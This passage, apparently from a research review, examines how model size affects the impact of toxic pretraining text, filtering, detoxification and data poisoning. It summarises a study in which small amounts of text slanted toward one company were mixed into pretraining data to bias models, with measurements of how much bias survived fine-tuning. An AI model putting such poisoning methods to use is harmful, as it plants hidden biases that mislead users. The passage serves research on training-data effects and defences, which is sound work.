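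Comparisons between model families are even less informative about the effect of size. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015, but these models also differed in their training data. Post-training can also hide a trend. In the Llama 2-Chat family, toxicity first fell and then rose as model size increased from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

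All of these studies hold the toxic share constant within a model family, so they measure how toxic a model is, not how much filtering its pretraining data would reduce that toxicity. Two models could both write something toxic for 35% of prompts, and the same filter could lower one to 30% and the other to 20%.

### Can large models absorb bad text?

A large model might be able to learn from abusive text without that interfering with what it learns from other text. Mohri and colleagues tested a related idea with low-quality text. They took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured prediction error on three cleaner collections of text.

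Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up with longer training. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with unfiltered text than with any of the five, once they had trained long enough. The whole study covered models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through a corpus of 670 million tokens, three passes through one of 2 billion, and ten through one of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would require about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for current leading models. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited.

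They did not measure toxic generation or toxicity identification, and their filters selected for language, repetition and quality. A model that predicts clean text well can still continue an insult with another insult, so the results are most relevant to the side effects of toxicity filters. If larger models can learn more from text that a filter would discard, the losses in question answering that Longpre and colleagues found could grow with model size.

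Another test by Mohri and colleagues suggests a limit to what increasing model size can do. They added documents with shuffled words to the corpus. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters predicted ordinary text better with most amounts of shuffled text in the corpus than with none. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, because no earlier text shows whether the document is shuffled. They do not expect larger models to change this.

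The same reasoning applies to toxic text. After a harmless opening, a larger model may be better at recognising that abuse is unlikely to follow. Without a prompt, a model of any size lacks that clue, so it should start toxic texts about as often as they occur in its training data. This inference comes from an experiment with meaningless text and needs a direct test.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggests that larger models are more sensitive to corrupted training data. It measures how much randomly corrupted training text raises a model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) on clean text, compared with a model trained only on clean text. Both the slope and the intercept of the fitted curve increased with model size. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Mohri and colleagues, who found a benefit only after long training.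 Random corruption is also a poor stand-in for abuse, which is usually meaningful and often grammatical.

### Does further training erase more in larger models?

Developers rarely release a base model unchanged, so it also matters how much of pretraining's effect survives later training. The available evidence is mixed.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies slanted text instead of toxic text. The researchers mixed small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company.

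When slanted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised that preference by 19 to 21 points in the base models, with no clear trend by size. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples then removed more of the effect in the larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or 14%. The share kept did not fall steadily with size, since a model with 709 million parameters kept only 4%.

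Wang and colleagues found that larger models took more effort to detoxify. This result is more directly relevant than the one about company preference because it concerns toxicity. A preference between two companies is also much narrower than a tendency to write abuse, which can take many forms and appear in almost any subject. If larger models were easier to detoxify after pretraining, the case for leaving some toxic text in would be stronger.

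For the small model that Longpre and colleagues trained, each year of mismatch between the pretraining data and the test data lowered performance by only 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle signs of when a text was written.

The age of a text and its toxicity are different properties, but recognising implied prejudice also depends on subtle differences in language. A very small model might learn little about these differences from any corpus, so filtering would barely reduce its ability to identify toxicity, while a larger model would lose more. If so, the small identification losses at 1.5 billion parameters could underestimate the losses in larger models. Testing the 20-million-parameter model at each toxicity threshold would take little compute and provide a first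 check.

### More room for a toxicity feature

If features overlap because a model has too few dimensions, as Li and colleagues propose, larger models may need less toxic text. For the 12 features in their toy experiment, doubling the dimensions from four to eight lowers the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two features, from 0.43 to 0.21. A wider model could therefore separate toxicity from other features with fewer toxic examples in its training data.

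Li and colleagues did not test this prediction by training larger models. It assumes the number of features stays the same, but a larger model probably learns more of them. With 24 features in eight dimensions, the minimum is 0.29.

If toxicity is strongly entangled with other features in a realistic model, the cause is more likely to be how training arranges the features than a shortage of directions. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound is close to 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. That is about 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions, the width Li and colleagues report for their models, and 0.022 for 2,048. Both values allow features to be almost perpendicular.

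Mohri and colleagues use another mathematical model to explain why size could help. In it, a simple linear network has to learn several unrelated tasks, and its rank r limits how many it can handle. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

The σ values are the strengths of the combined problem's components, in descending order, and ρ is the number of components. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, a network of rank 1 has an error of 2² + 1² = 5, and one of rank 2 has an error of 1² = 1. At rank 3, the error is zero and the tasks no longer interfere.

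If the tasks also have unrelated outputs and are otherwise equally strong, each σ² is proportional to how often its task occurs. A network without enough capacity for every task then drops the rarest first. By this reasoning, a small model might fail to learn about toxicity from a low share of toxic text that would be enough for a larger model. However, toxic text shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with harmless text, so the assumption that the tasks are unrelated does not hold.

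Some evidence from actual language models fits the prediction. In Merullo and colleagues' study of facts, OLMo-7B needed fewer than half as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B to represent a relation in a simple form. Whether the same holds for toxicity is unknown.

### A small share of a large corpus

Larger models usually train on more text, so the same percentage of toxic text means more toxic tokens. The table compares three experiments to a hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

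| Training data | Total tokens | Toxic share | Toxic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, largest 4chan dose | 25.7 billion | 21.8% | 5.6 billion |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, original data | 300 billion | 4.1% | 12 billion |
| Imaginary large corpus | 15 trillion | 0.1% | 15 billion |
| Longpre and colleagues, full C4 | 185 billion | 24.2% | 45 billion |

These counts are only roughly comparable, because the first includes every 4chan post, while the other two include only text that Perspective flagged. The C4 figure assumes that the 24.2% is a share of text, not of documents. Even so, a 0.1% share of the large corpus would contain nearly three times as many toxic tokens as the largest 4chan dose.

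Matching the percentage instead would require 1.5 trillion tokens of toxic text, which is 10% of 15 trillion. A developer who relied on the same 4chan collection would have to repeat it about 270 times. The 10% share that worked best after steering in a small model is therefore not a guide for training a large one.

The share of toxic examples in the training data probably affects generation more than their number does. Friedrich and colleagues trained image models on collections of different sizes, each with 1.2% unsafe images. Unsafe images made up 21.5% of the output when the collection had one million images (12,000 unsafe) and 20.6% when it had eight million (96,000 unsafe), a difference that was not statistically significant. Doubling the length of training at a share of 0.6% raised unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Friedrich and colleagues limit their conclusion to a fixed training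 budget, and a collection of only 100,000 images did not follow the pattern.

For what a model learns about a particular subject, the number of slanted tokens may matter more than their share. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, larger models were trained on more slanted text. At a share of 0.01%, the effect was 9.5 points with 65 million parameters and 17.6 points with 709 million. At a tenth of that share, the larger model was trained on about 280,000 slanted tokens, close to the smaller model's 260,000 at 0.01%, and the effect fell to 11.1 points. The effects were further apart in another comparison, where models were trained on 500,000 to 600,000 slanted tokens. The effect was 16.0 points with 150 million parameters and 11.2 points with 1.3 billion.

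If toxic generation depends on the share of toxic text in the corpus and toxicity identification depends on the number of toxic examples, the trade-off between them should ease as corpora grow. A large corpus could contain enough toxic examples for a model to learn to recognise them, while their share stayed too low to make the model write toxic text often.

Identification may not depend only on the number of toxic tokens. Training reduces a model's average error, and at a share of 0.1%, toxic text contributes little to that average however large the corpus is. Prabhumoye and colleagues' models for the original data were trained on more than twice as many toxic tokens as the largest 4chan dose supplied, yet even the one with 8.3 billion parameters did little better than chance at identifying offensive text.
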